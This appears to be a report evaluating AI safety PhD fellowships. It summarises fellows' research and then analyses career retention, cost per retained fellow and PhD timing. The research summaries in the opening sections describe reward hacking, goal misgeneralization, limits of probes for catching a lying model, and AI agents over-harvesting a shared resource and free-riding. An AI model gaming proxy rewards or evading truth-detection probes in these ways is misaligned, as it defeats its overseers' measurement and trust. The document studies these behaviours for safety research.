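They proposed choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze would then get more mazes where the cheese has moved. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the problem. The practical versions usually worked even when unusual levels were much rarer than ordinary training could handle, although one did worse in the most complex game because it estimated the best possible score poorly. The method also needs a correct reward in the unusual levels, which designers may not have.

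Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model trained on questions whose correct answer was always A. The model learned to choose answers by position, much as the CoinRun agent learned to run right.

### Rewards that stop measuring what people want

In CoinRun, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. Reward hacking, by contrast, starts with an imperfect reward. Designers often cannot measure what they want, so they use a proxy, and a system can score well on the proxy while doing badly at the real task.

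Reward hacking is hard to define precisely because not every reward that leads to bad results is a reasonable proxy. A reward that was always the opposite of the true goal, for example, would not be one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) requires a proxy to correlate with the true goal during ordinary behaviour, which the paper calls the base policy. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy and getting a worse result on the true goal than ordinary behaviour would have given.

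One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is high average speed, which normally shortens journeys. But cars trained only to raise average speed blocked the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars waiting behind them never joined it.

Human drivers hardly ever park on a slip road, so ordinary driving gives no evidence that average speed is a good measure there. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a system for reaching situations that are rare in ordinary behaviour. It maximises

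proxy reward − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²).

Here r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, and σ is the usual spread of the proxy reward. The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the system has moved from the situations and actions that ordinary behaviour produces.

Suppose cars normally block a slip road 1% of the time, and r is 0.6. A new policy that blocks it 2% of the time has a χ² of about 0.01 and a penalty of 0.08σ. If the policy blocks it half the time, χ² is about 24 and the penalty is 3.9σ, so the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 3.9 times its usual spread before the theorem guaranteed any true improvement.

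Chatbot developers already use a penalty to keep a model close to its earlier behaviour. The penalty compares the probability of each action, not how often the system reaches each situation, so it can miss small changes that add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system gave slightly less insulin each time to save money. Each dose looked nearly normal, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

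The table shows the true reward in each of the five test environments, where higher is better. The usual penalty compares actions, and the new one compares situations and actions together.

| Task | Ordinary behaviour | Proxy alone | Usual penalty | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
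| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

The new penalty did best in every row, but by very different margins. For the chatbot, its lead over the usual penalty was smaller than the variation between training runs. In the pandemic simulation, it prevented a disastrous score but fell far short of the −2.65 scored by a system trained on the true reward.

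These results also use the penalty strength that gave each method the highest true reward. A designer who needs a proxy can't measure the true reward, so they couldn't choose the strength this way. They could set it with the formula, but they would have to estimate r. The new penalty did work well over a wider range of strengths, though.

Laidlaw was the first author, and Anca Dragan was one of Laidlaw's PhD advisors. Huang and colleagues independently proposed a χ² penalty for chatbot training in 2024, mostly on theoretical grounds. For a chatbot that gives single answers, comparing actions and comparing situations are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two to differ once developers trained models to use tools or hold long conversations, so the diabetes result may be a better guide to today's AI agents than the chatbot result.

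### Looking for truth inside a language model

A language model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to please human raters may say false things that the raters believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of truth in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text, rather than in its answers. Their method used no labels showing which statements were true.

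Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A small classifier called a probe reads the activations for each statement and estimates the probability that it is true. These probabilities are p⁺ for the "yes" version and p⁻ for the "no" version. Training makes the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

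(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part of the loss is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when at least one probability is close to zero. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, so the probe cannot get a low loss by always giving 0.5. The researchers also subtracted the average activation of the "yes" statements from each "yes" statement's activations, and did the same for the "no" statements, to stop the probe from just detecting the last word.

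They tested six models on ten sets of questions. Their averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the same data. Contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the new method missed.

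The researchers also put incorrectly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This reduced one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct examples had a similar effect on the model, so the unfamiliar prompt may have caused the drop, rather than the false answers. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the model encoded correct answers that it didn't output. Burns and Haotian Ye contributed equally to the paper.

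Burns and colleagues had argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent. For example, a probe can give the "yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "no" statement 0 when the question mentions an animal, and reverse them when the question doesn't. Its loss is then zero, although it detects mentions of animals rather than truth.

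They also tested whether this happens in real models by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many of the probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, they added the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes detected her opinion of the film.

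The activations still contained information about the reviews, but a more prominent feature had hidden it. Even without such features, the special loss may have mattered little. In the original paper, a standard statistical method that finds the largest difference between the paired activations scored 70.1%, only about one point below the method that used the special loss. Most of the accuracy probably came from using pairs of opposite statements.

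Later methods have a related problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. Without being told this, a model using the paper's new method did no better than guessing. Contrast-consistent search is still useful as a comparison, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) examines it alongside other methods. But a safety team could not rely on contrast-consistent search to catch a lying model, because the probe might have learned what the model expects someone else to believe.

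### Look-ahead in a chess network

Burns tried to find out what information a network holds, and Jenner studied how networks reach decisions. Some safety researchers worry that a network could learn to plan towards goals its designers did not choose. To look for such planning, researchers first need to know whether networks learn to look ahead at all or only learn rules of thumb.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. With the search turned off, the network chose each move from the current position in a single pass and still played at a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

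They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 or so that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network only has to choose the knight move, so if it relies on information about h4, it is probably taking the rook's later move into account.

To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the best move. They then copied the network's internal values for one square from the changed position into its calculation for the original. A large effect on the network's choice of move means that the square held information the network needed.

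Changing the values for the square where the player's next move would end had an unusually large effect. In one of the middle layers, this reduced the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would lower a 50% probability to 13%. Changing the values for the most influential unrelated square would lower it only to about 37%.

The researchers also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this one connection, out of about 1.5 million similar values, could cut a 50% probability to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a probe to predict the player's next move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe could not have worked out the moves by itself.

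This is stronger evidence than Burns had, because the researchers changed the network's internal values and saw its choices change. But they chose difficult puzzles that the network solved. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not capture the piece that had just moved. The researchers followed only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares several plans. Jenner led the project, developing ideas, running experiments and writing the paper.

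Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz found that the network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, counting each player's turn as a move, with evidence that it also considered several lines of play. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner's tests on what it calls forgotten puzzles and argues that habits learned in training can override look-ahead, so finding a planning mechanism inside a network does not guarantee that the network will act on the plan.

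### Can AI agents share a lake?

The other four papers each concern a single system, but Zhijing Jin studied whether several AI agents could avoid ruining a resource they share. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which language models fish in a lake, graze sheep or run factories beside a river.

In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, the lake starts the second month with 80 tons and the third with 40, which is less than the 60 tons the agents would take.

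The main measure is the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource lasts all 12 months. The researchers ran each model five times in each of the three settings, for 15 runs per model. The resource lasted the full year in eight runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o (53.3%), seven with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and six with GPT-4-turbo. With eight of the 13 models in the main results, it never did. With so few runs, the order of the top three could easily be due to chance, but the gap between them and the weakest models is clear.

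Among the four best models, agents overused the resource by 22% more when they could not communicate. When the researchers added a greedy agent to a group of four GPT-4o agents that had been given three months to cooperate, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

The paper's most hopeful result came from universalization, the moral idea of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. When the researchers added a sentence telling agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, groups survived four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave agents the sustainable limit, which many models struggled to calculate, so some of the improvement may have come from having that number rather than from moral reasoning.

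Jin shared first authorship equally with Giorgio Piatti and Max Kleiman-Weiner. They suggested that agents failed because they could not think through the long-term effects of greed. Models have become much better at reasoning since then, so the 2024 scores are out of date, but better reasoning does not seem to be enough. The Future of Life Institute lists a 2025 paper from Jin's lab, *Corrupted by Reasoning*. According to its title, reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, where everyone benefits from a shared fund but each player can gain by letting others pay for it.

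Other researchers have used the simulation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a GovSim setting to study how agents govern themselves. It cites a separate reproducibility study and an April 2026 paper, co-authored by Jin, on whether elected leaders help groups of AI agents cooperate.

### Did the fellowships pay for this work?

A fellow's paper may predate the fellowship, appear during it without mentioning it, or acknowledge it as a funding source. Only an acknowledgement is good evidence that the fellowship supported the work. The table shows whether the five papers and Anwar's study of goal misgeneralization include one.

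| Paper | First posted | Fellow and class | Support named in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | May 2021 | Langosco, 2022 | AI Safety Camp; Open Philanthropy |
| Burns and colleagues | December 2022 | Burns, 2021 | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | March 2024 | Laidlaw, 2022 (deferred to 2023) | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship; a US defence fellowship; research grants |
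| Piatti and colleagues | April 2024 | Jin, 2022 | PhD fellowships from both funders; Cooperative AI Foundation; other grants |
| Jenner and colleagues | June 2024 | Jenner, 2022 | Open Philanthropy; Future of Life Institute; Schmidt Futures |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | July 2025 | Anwar, 2022 | A Cambridge fellowship held by another author |

Open Philanthropy helped fund Langosco's paper, but the money must at first have come from a grant other than the fellowship, because Langosco and colleagues first posted the paper about a year before Open Philanthropy chose the 2022 class. They revised the paper before it appeared at a conference in 2022. The paper may well have helped Langosco win the fellowship.

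The link between fellowship and research is clearest for Burns, Laidlaw and Jin, whose papers name their fellowships. Jenner's paper names both of the fellowship's funders but not the fellowship itself, so a separate grant could have contributed. Anwar's paper appeared within five years of the award, but nothing in it connects the work to the funding.

A paper may clearly acknowledge an award without having depended on it. Laidlaw also held a US National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate fellowship and might have done the same research without Open Philanthropy's funding. Jin's project used German, Swiss and American research money as well as the two fellowships.

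These papers are also not typical of the fellows' work. They are unusually easy to connect to safety and, apart from Laidlaw's, have attracted detailed follow-up work. None is by a fellow from Open Philanthropy's first three classes, in which few students were mainly interested in alignment. Measuring average output would require a list of everything the 53 fellows published, including the papers that nobody followed up. The sample does show the range of safety research that the two programmes supported, from mathematical definitions and experiments on the inner workings of neural networks to simulated societies of AI agents.

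## Where did the fellows go, and how many stayed in AI safety?

Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have together named 53 PhD fellows. The fifteen in Open Philanthropy's 2018 and 2019 classes have the longest track records. They won their awards at least seven years ago, so they have had time to finish a doctorate and find a job. On the latest evidence, six of the fifteen (40%) work mainly on making AI safer, more reliable or easier to understand, and none work mainly on existential safety.

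The table gives the latest known position of all fifteen and of four fellows from later classes. Each date shows when the most recent evidence was published, which for Felix Berkenkamp was two years ago.

| Class | Fellow | Position | Main subject | Date | Safety or reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Felix Berkenkamp | Research scientist, Bosch | Learning by trial and error, including safe exploration | 2024 | Yes |
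| 2018 | Noam Brown | Researcher, OpenAI | Reasoning models | 2026 | No |
| 2018 | Ruth Fong | Lecturer, Princeton | Teaching; explainable AI | July 2026 | Yes |
| 2018 | Jon Gauthier | Postdoctoral researcher, UC San Francisco | Language and the brain | July 2026 | No |
| 2018 | Michael Janner | Researcher, OpenAI | Language models and ChatGPT | March 2026 | No |
| 2018 | Chris Maddison | Assistant professor, Toronto | Learning from scarce data | April 2026 | No |
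| 2018 | Aditi Raghunathan | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Failures of frontier models | August 2026 | Yes |
| 2019 | Julius Adebayo | Chief executive, Guide Labs | Interpretable language models | March 2026 | Yes |
| 2019 | Aidan Gomez | Chief executive, Cohere | Running an AI model company | August 2026 | No |
| 2019 | Andrew Ilyas | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Reliable machine learning | April 2026 | Yes |
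| 2019 | Pratyusha Kalluri | Employer not found | How AI shifts power | June 2026 | No |
| 2019 | Siddharth Karamcheti | Assistant professor, Georgia Tech | Robot learning | August 2026 | No |
| 2019 | Lydia T. Liu | Assistant professor, Princeton | Algorithmic decisions and welfare | August 2026 | No |
| 2019 | Smitha Milli | Research scientist, Meta | Alignment with many groups' values | May 2026 | Yes |
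| 2019 | Max Simchowitz | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon | Theory of robot learning | January 2026 | No |
| 2020 | Cody Coleman | Chief executive, Coactive AI | Searching images and video | June 2026 | No |
| 2020 | Clare Lyle | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Reinforcement learning | February 2026 | No |
| 2020 | Alex Tamkin | Research scientist, Anthropic | Understanding models and their effects | August 2026 | Unclear |
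| 2022 | Zhijing Jin (both programmes) | Assistant professor, Toronto | Safety and social behaviour of language models | October 2026 | Yes |

We can give the percentage of fellows who stayed in AI safety only for the 2018 and 2019 classes. The four later fellows are examples, so a percentage based on them would depend entirely on which fellows were chosen.

### Three ways to count who stayed

A former fellow can count as retained because of what they study or where they work. The narrowest rule includes only people whose main work is existential safety. A reliability rule includes anyone whose main work is to make AI safer, more dependable or easier to understand, so it covers robustness, interpretability and alignment. An employer rule includes anyone who works for a safety organisation or on a safety team, whatever they research.

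| Rule | 2018 class | 2019 class | Both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential safety | 0 of 7 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 15 (0%) |
| Reliability | 3 of 7 (43%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Employer | 0 of 7 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 15 (7%) |

The zeros in the top row are based on short professional profiles, none of which describes existential safety as the person's main work. Some of the six may privately see their research as existential safety work. Raghunathan and Adebayo are the closest to qualifying, and counting both would raise the rate to 13%.

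Only Adebayo meets the employer rule, and only if a company that sells interpretable models counts as a safety organisation. The rule excludes Raghunathan because a computer science department is not a safety organisation, but it would include an accountant at a safety charity. It suits a programme that trains staff for particular organisations better than one that trains academics.

Three of the six people who meet the reliability rule are debatable. Fong's job is mainly teaching, Berkenkamp may have moved since 2024, and Milli's work is more about whose values an AI system should reflect than about whether it fails. Without them, the rate is 3 of 15, or 20%. A funder that regards harm to society as a safety problem could instead keep all six, add Liu and Kalluri, and report 8 of 15, or 53%. The rate for the same fifteen people can therefore range from 0% to 53%, depending on a definition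 that funders seldom publish.

### University careers

Eight of the fifteen work at universities, and six of those are assistant professors. Three of the six are at Carnegie Mellon.

Raghunathan's career shows the most direct link between the fellowship and later safety research. As a second-year student, she wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable even under attack, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. She now studies the root causes of failures in frontier models and looks for principled ways to make them safer, according to TWIML's *Aditi Raghunathan*. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* describes a project on AI that keeps working outside controlled conditions. Open Philanthropy later supported her research group, along with Apple, Google and others, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*. Because of this later funding, her staying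 in the field can't be credited to the fellowship alone.

Ilyas wanted to build robust and reliable systems in 2019 and still does. Stanford's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* (2024) announced his temporary post there and described his search for general principles that would let people trust a model's results. The evidence for his present job is weaker because it comes from Wikipedia's *Draft:Andrew Ilyas*, which a volunteer editor declined to publish in April 2026.

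Fong teaches introductory courses and studies ways to understand AI models after training, according to Princeton's *Ruth Fong*. As a Princeton undergraduate, Joie Zhang took or helped teach an introduction to machine learning that had Fong as one of its three instructors. Zhang graduated in 2026 and joined that year's class of Buterin fellows. One course probably didn't decide Zhang's career, but a count of former fellows would not measure this kind of influence.

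The other five academics have mostly continued the research that won them the award. Maddison wants to build AI for medicine and biology that can learn from little data, though the University of Toronto has listed him as on leave. Gauthier uses computational models of language to explain brain activity. Karamcheti finished his PhD in 2025 and works on robots that collaborate with people, according to Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti*.

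Liu and Simchowitz are harder to classify. Lydia Liu, at Princeton, describes research on the theory of algorithmic decisions, with a focus on welfare and effects on society. Simchowitz mainly studies how robots learn, but he is also interested in what happens when a system meets conditions unlike those in its training, a problem many safety researchers care about. It doesn't appear to be his main subject, so he doesn't meet the reliability rule, though a more generous reader could count him.

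A professor counts as one person in a retention rate but may supervise dozens of students. A professor who works on safety is therefore more valuable than the rate suggests, and one who moves away from safety also leads future students away from it.

### Companies and founders

Four of the fifteen work for companies. Brown and Janner both work at OpenAI on making models more capable. Before that, Brown was at Meta, where he helped build CICERO, the first AI to reach human-level performance in the strategy game Diplomacy.

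Brown's doctoral work on poker seems to have led fairly directly to his present research. In 2015 he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon challenged four leading professionals to 80,000 hands of poker, and their program lost. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, Brown (2026) discussed this match when explaining reasoning models, which use more computing power while answering a question. Earlier progress had come mainly from using more during training.

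When Janner won the fellowship, he wanted machines to solve problems flexibly, as people do. He later worked on language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT. His page still listed him at OpenAI in a copy that the web index NetAtlas updated in March 2026.

Neither man left AI safety, since neither had proposed to work on it, and Open Philanthropy's terms did not discourage jobs like theirs. A funder that thinks AI is advancing too quickly might still consider these the two worst outcomes in the class, while one that expects capable researchers to improve decisions inside leading companies might be pleased with both.

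Berkenkamp went to Bosch, a quite different kind of company. Its page *Felix Berkenkamp* describes research on machines that use their own uncertainty to learn efficiently without breaking safety constraints. This research is close to his 2018 proposal and concerns the safety of industrial equipment.

Milli works on pluralistic alignment and collective governance in the AI and society group at Meta's research lab, according to Foresight Institute's *Smitha Milli*. Between the PhD and Meta, they held a postdoctoral position at Cornell Tech, again funded by Open Philanthropy, according to Knight First Amendment Institute's *Smitha Milli*. There they studied how social media rankings amplify divisive posts and how to rank comments so that more viewpoints appear. Milli passes the reliability rule, yet Meta is one of the five companies named in the Buterin pledge, so one funder could report this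 job as a success while the other would ask for half the salary.

Gomez and Adebayo both run AI companies. Gomez co-founded Cohere, which develops its own large models. In October 2025 he said he hoped to list the company on the stock market soon, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Cohere Looking to IPO ‘Soon,’ CEO Gomez Says* (2025). His best-known contribution to AI came two years before the award. While at Google Brain, he co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, according to AI for Good's *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*.

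Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* describes Gomez as having a humanist stance on AI and its risks and an interest in building much larger networks. Open Philanthropy therefore knew what he wanted to build, and Cohere is largely consistent with those plans.

Adebayo turned his research into a product. In 2019 he was looking for provable ways to make algorithms robust and reliable. Adebayo (2024) argued in *Interpretable Intelligence* that researchers who try to explain finished models have produced plausible explanations but no system that people can reliably steer. His company, Guide Labs, designs models to be understandable from the start. According to a report quoted by MIT News, every token, or piece of text, from its language model can be traced to its origins in the training data. This would help someone find out why a model repeated a false claim, but it would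 be less useful for judging whether a model might behave differently when unobserved.

### The later classes

Tamkin's career shows how much a fellow's classification can depend on which profile is used. As a student he asked how people could understand and guide systems that learn general-purpose representations of the world. *Alex Tamkin*, a profile by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, describes his work as understanding and controlling large language models, which would pass the reliability rule. Tamkin lists projects on how people use Anthropic's models, on AI's economic effects and on a new interface for working with its assistant Claude, which are closer to social science and product design. Both descriptions can be accurate, because researchers often do several things at once.

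Lyle studies reinforcement learning at DeepMind, which fits her earlier interest in the theory of machine learning. Coleman wanted to make machine learning cheaper and easier to use. He now runs Coactive AI, which lets businesses search and analyse their images, audio and video, according to MIT's *Helping machines understand visual content with AI* (2025).

Several other fellows from these classes went to safety organisations. Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, co-founded the Center for AI Safety in 2022, and Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI the same year. Ethan Perez joined Anthropic and has led safety research there. Peter Henderson became a professor at Princeton, where he combines machine learning with law and policy, two interests Open Philanthropy noted when it chose him. The 2018 and 2019 classes, in which only one fellow passed the employer rule, would therefore be a poor guide to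 the later classes, which also included many more alignment students.

However, these careers don't show that the fellowship drew anyone into safety. Hendrycks, Perez and Gleave were already working on safety or something close to it when they applied, and Gleave co-founded his organisation within months of the award.

The Buterin fellowship is too young for a useful retention rate. The Future of Life Institute lists a university for each of its 17 fellows but a post-PhD job only for Jin. Five-year awards from 2022 run until 2027, so even the first class may include students who have not finished. Fellows must work on existential safety to keep their funding, so counting current students as retained would mostly measure whether they follow the award's rules.

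Jin would pass the reliability rule. The papers that the Future of Life Institute lists from her lab include a test of whether language models assist with socially harmful requests, a method for making models safer, and a study of how further training can weaken a model's safeguards. It is less clear whether her work counts as existential safety research, since other papers concern politics and human rights.

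Three fellows from the first class on the same list, Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar, were at different universities but all helped write a 2023 paper on the limits of training AI with human feedback. Their collaboration is a sign of the community that both funders hoped to build. They may have met through the fellowship, but alignment research is a small field and they would probably have met anyway.

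### Did the fellowship keep people in safety?

The fellows' interests at the time of selection predict their later work well. Of the fifteen fellows in the first two classes, seven were mainly interested in alignment, robustness or interpretability, and six of those seven pass the reliability rule today. The exception is Kalluri, who started with interpretability and now studies how AI concentrates power. Kalluri objects to describing AI as an apolitical "black box", so one could see the later work as a new approach to understanding AI.

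None of the other eight passes. Their careers show no sign that money and a like-minded community drew excellent machine learning researchers into safety, if that was what Open Philanthropy hoped for. This is the most discouraging result for the broad definition. Many researchers did move into safety after 2019, as Open Philanthropy reported, but these eight apparently did not.

Eight people are too few to rule out a modest effect. If the fellowship gave each of them a 15% chance of moving into safety, there would be a 27% chance that nobody moved. Some may also move into safety later, or may have helped the field in ways that don't appear in a job description.

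The six who stayed are more encouraging, but it is hard to know how much. All six kept working on some form of reliability over those seven years, while AI companies competed fiercely for people with their skills. The award may have given them time to build a reputation in a subject that an advisor's grant would not have covered, or they may have been committed to the subject from the start and would have stayed in it on other funding.

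Career success is equally poor evidence, because the funder selected for it. Four fellows in these two classes already had best paper awards: Brown, Liu, Maddison and Simchowitz. A funder that chose only by academic record would have favored them. Three are now assistant professors and the fourth is a prominent researcher at OpenAI, but none passes the reliability rule for staying in safety.

With so few fellows, even a perfect comparison with applicants who narrowly missed an award could easily miss a real effect. If 20% of near-miss applicants end up in safety and the fellowship doubles that share to 40%, a study would need roughly 80 fellows and 80 near-miss applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, but Open Philanthropy chose only 41 fellows in five years.

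The 40% is only a rough guide to what similar programmes would achieve, because a programme with a true long-run rate between about 20% and 64% could plausibly produce six out of fifteen.

A funder could learn more from a few detailed interviews. It could ask each fellow what other funding they had, which topic that funding would have required, and when they made their most important decisions. Fellows may flatter a funder they hope to apply to again, so it would be better to interview their advisors too. It would also be better to ask the questions both before and after the award than to rely on memory.

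Missing information could also distort the rate. Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowship's *About Pratyusha Kalluri* gives Kalluri's degrees but no employer after the PhD. Leaving Kalluri out barely changes the rate under the employer rule, which is 7% whether the denominator is 14 or 15. Missing information could matter more in a larger class, because people who leave research have less reason to keep a public page, and leaving them out makes the rate too high.

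Researchers also tend to describe themselves in the terms current at the time. An older profile of Raghunathan mentions making machine learning "more reliable and robust", and a newer one mentions the safety of frontier models. Her research may have changed as the models did, or safety may have become the more familiar word. Someone coding the two profiles without knowing they describe the same person might put them in different categories.

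### Comparison with shorter programmes

The closest comparable data come from a forum user who reviewed the profiles of 647 people from nine shorter fellowships in AI safety, governance and related fields, including MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers. The user estimated that about 30 of them (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies but not on an explicit safety team.

In Open Philanthropy's first two classes, Brown and Janner make up 13%, three times the share in the shorter programmes. Adding Gomez, whose company also develops large models, would bring it to 20%. A higher share is expected because Open Philanthropy selected strong machine learning researchers, while the shorter programmes select people who want to work on safety or governance. But the figure depends on two or three people, so one job change would move it by about seven percentage points.

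The two groups have also had very different amounts of time to leave the field. If 5% of the remaining fellows left each year, 95% of a class would remain after one year and 70% after seven. A programme that counts its alumni soon after they finish will therefore show higher retention than one that counts them years later, even if its fellows are no more committed.

The user judged by eye who counted as working in safety, partly from data that AI tools had extracted, and called the results directional. Also, 11.1% of the 647 went on to another fellowship. They were still in the field, but many may not yet have had a permanent job in it, while almost all the Open Philanthropy fellows in the table are well past that stage. A fairer comparison would apply one written rule to both groups at the same interval after the award.

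### The cost of one retained fellow

Open Philanthropy awarded $3.57 million to its first two classes. Six of those fellows passed the reliability rule, so the cost per retained fellow was $595,000, about the same as a full five-year fellowship at MIT. Each class retained three people, but the cost per retained fellow rose from $415,000 in the 2018 class to $775,000 in the 2019 class because the later awards covered more years of American tuition.

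These figures treat everyone who stayed as a result of the award. A more useful calculation leaves out the people who would have stayed without it:

cost per additional fellow = total awards ÷ (fellows retained − fellows who would have stayed anyway)

If three of the six would have stayed anyway, the cost doubles to $1.19 million. The table shows the same calculation for narrower and broader counts, again assuming that half would have stayed anyway.

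| Who counts as retained | Fellows | Cost per retained fellow | Cost per additional fellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Adebayo, Ilyas and Raghunathan | 3 | $1.19 million | $2.38 million |
| Everyone who passes the reliability rule | 6 | $595,000 | $1.19 million |
| The same six, plus Kalluri and Liu | 8 | $446,000 | $893,000 |

The assumption that half of the six would not have continued without the funding could be generous, since all six were already interested in the same kind of work when they applied. If five would have continued anyway, the $3.57 million produced one additional researcher, and if all six would have, it produced none. The result depends far more on how many would have continued anyway than on tuition or the size of the stipend, which funders can control.

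The calculation also excludes the research fellows did during the award, the students they later taught, and anything the other nine achieved, some of which a funder might value highly. On the other hand, it leaves out Open Philanthropy's later support for Raghunathan and Milli, which may have done as much as the fellowship to keep them in the field. A funder worried about faster AI progress might subtract something for Brown, Janner and Gomez, unless it thought they would have done the same work without the money.

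The two programmes shared five fellows, who can easily be double-counted. Each funder paid half of Jin's award, for example. If both count her as one retained fellow but include only their own spending, each appears to have kept a researcher in the field for half the true cost. The funders should either combine their spending and count her once, or each count her as half a fellow.

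## Is a five-year PhD worth funding if powerful AI may arrive sooner?

A student who applies to American PhD programmes in December 2026 will usually start in September 2027 and, at the median length of 5.7 years, finish in 2033. Several well-known forecasters expect AI to outperform the best human researchers well before then. Others don't expect this until 2040 or 2050, which would leave time for a degree and much of a career. People in AI safety call these estimates timelines and have argued for years about how much timelines should affect the decision to do a PhD.

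### The case against a PhD

*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an undated forum post, makes the most detailed case against a PhD. Its author left a PhD in technical AI safety in Germany. Many of the objections would apply even if AI advanced slowly. The author thinks most academic papers have no effect outside academia, often because they address problems that don't matter in practice. Company employees hear about new safety problems as they arise and learn what evidence would persuade the people in charge, while academics often have to guess and can spend years on a wrong guess.

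The delay is a bigger problem if timelines are short. The most influential academic jobs come even later than the PhD. Zhijing Jin, a 2022 fellow, is already an assistant professor, but any PhD student who joins her lab now will need years to finish.

Academics also have less computing power than companies and often can't inspect the most advanced models. In the comments, the author called computing a "medium-sized deal". A student can show that an idea works on a model with about 7 billion parameters, but someone with a larger budget then has to like the result enough to try it on a larger model. Work on interpretability, benchmarks and theory is less affected, but the author still regularly gave up on ideas for lack of computing power.

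Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, noticed that this problem is worst when timelines are short (*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, 2023). Lawsen explained that powerful AI will probably come soon only if something like today's leading models can scale up to it. In that case, the most relevant research would use those models, which academics find hardest to study.

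The gap in resources has probably widened since. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported that the heaviest tenth of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 a day in the summer of 2026 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). At that rate, a fellow's $10,000 research fund would last less than a day and a half.

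A student who skips the PhD could try for a job at a safety organisation, a shorter research programme or a start-up. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that machine learning employers care more about good work than about degrees, and that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degrees.

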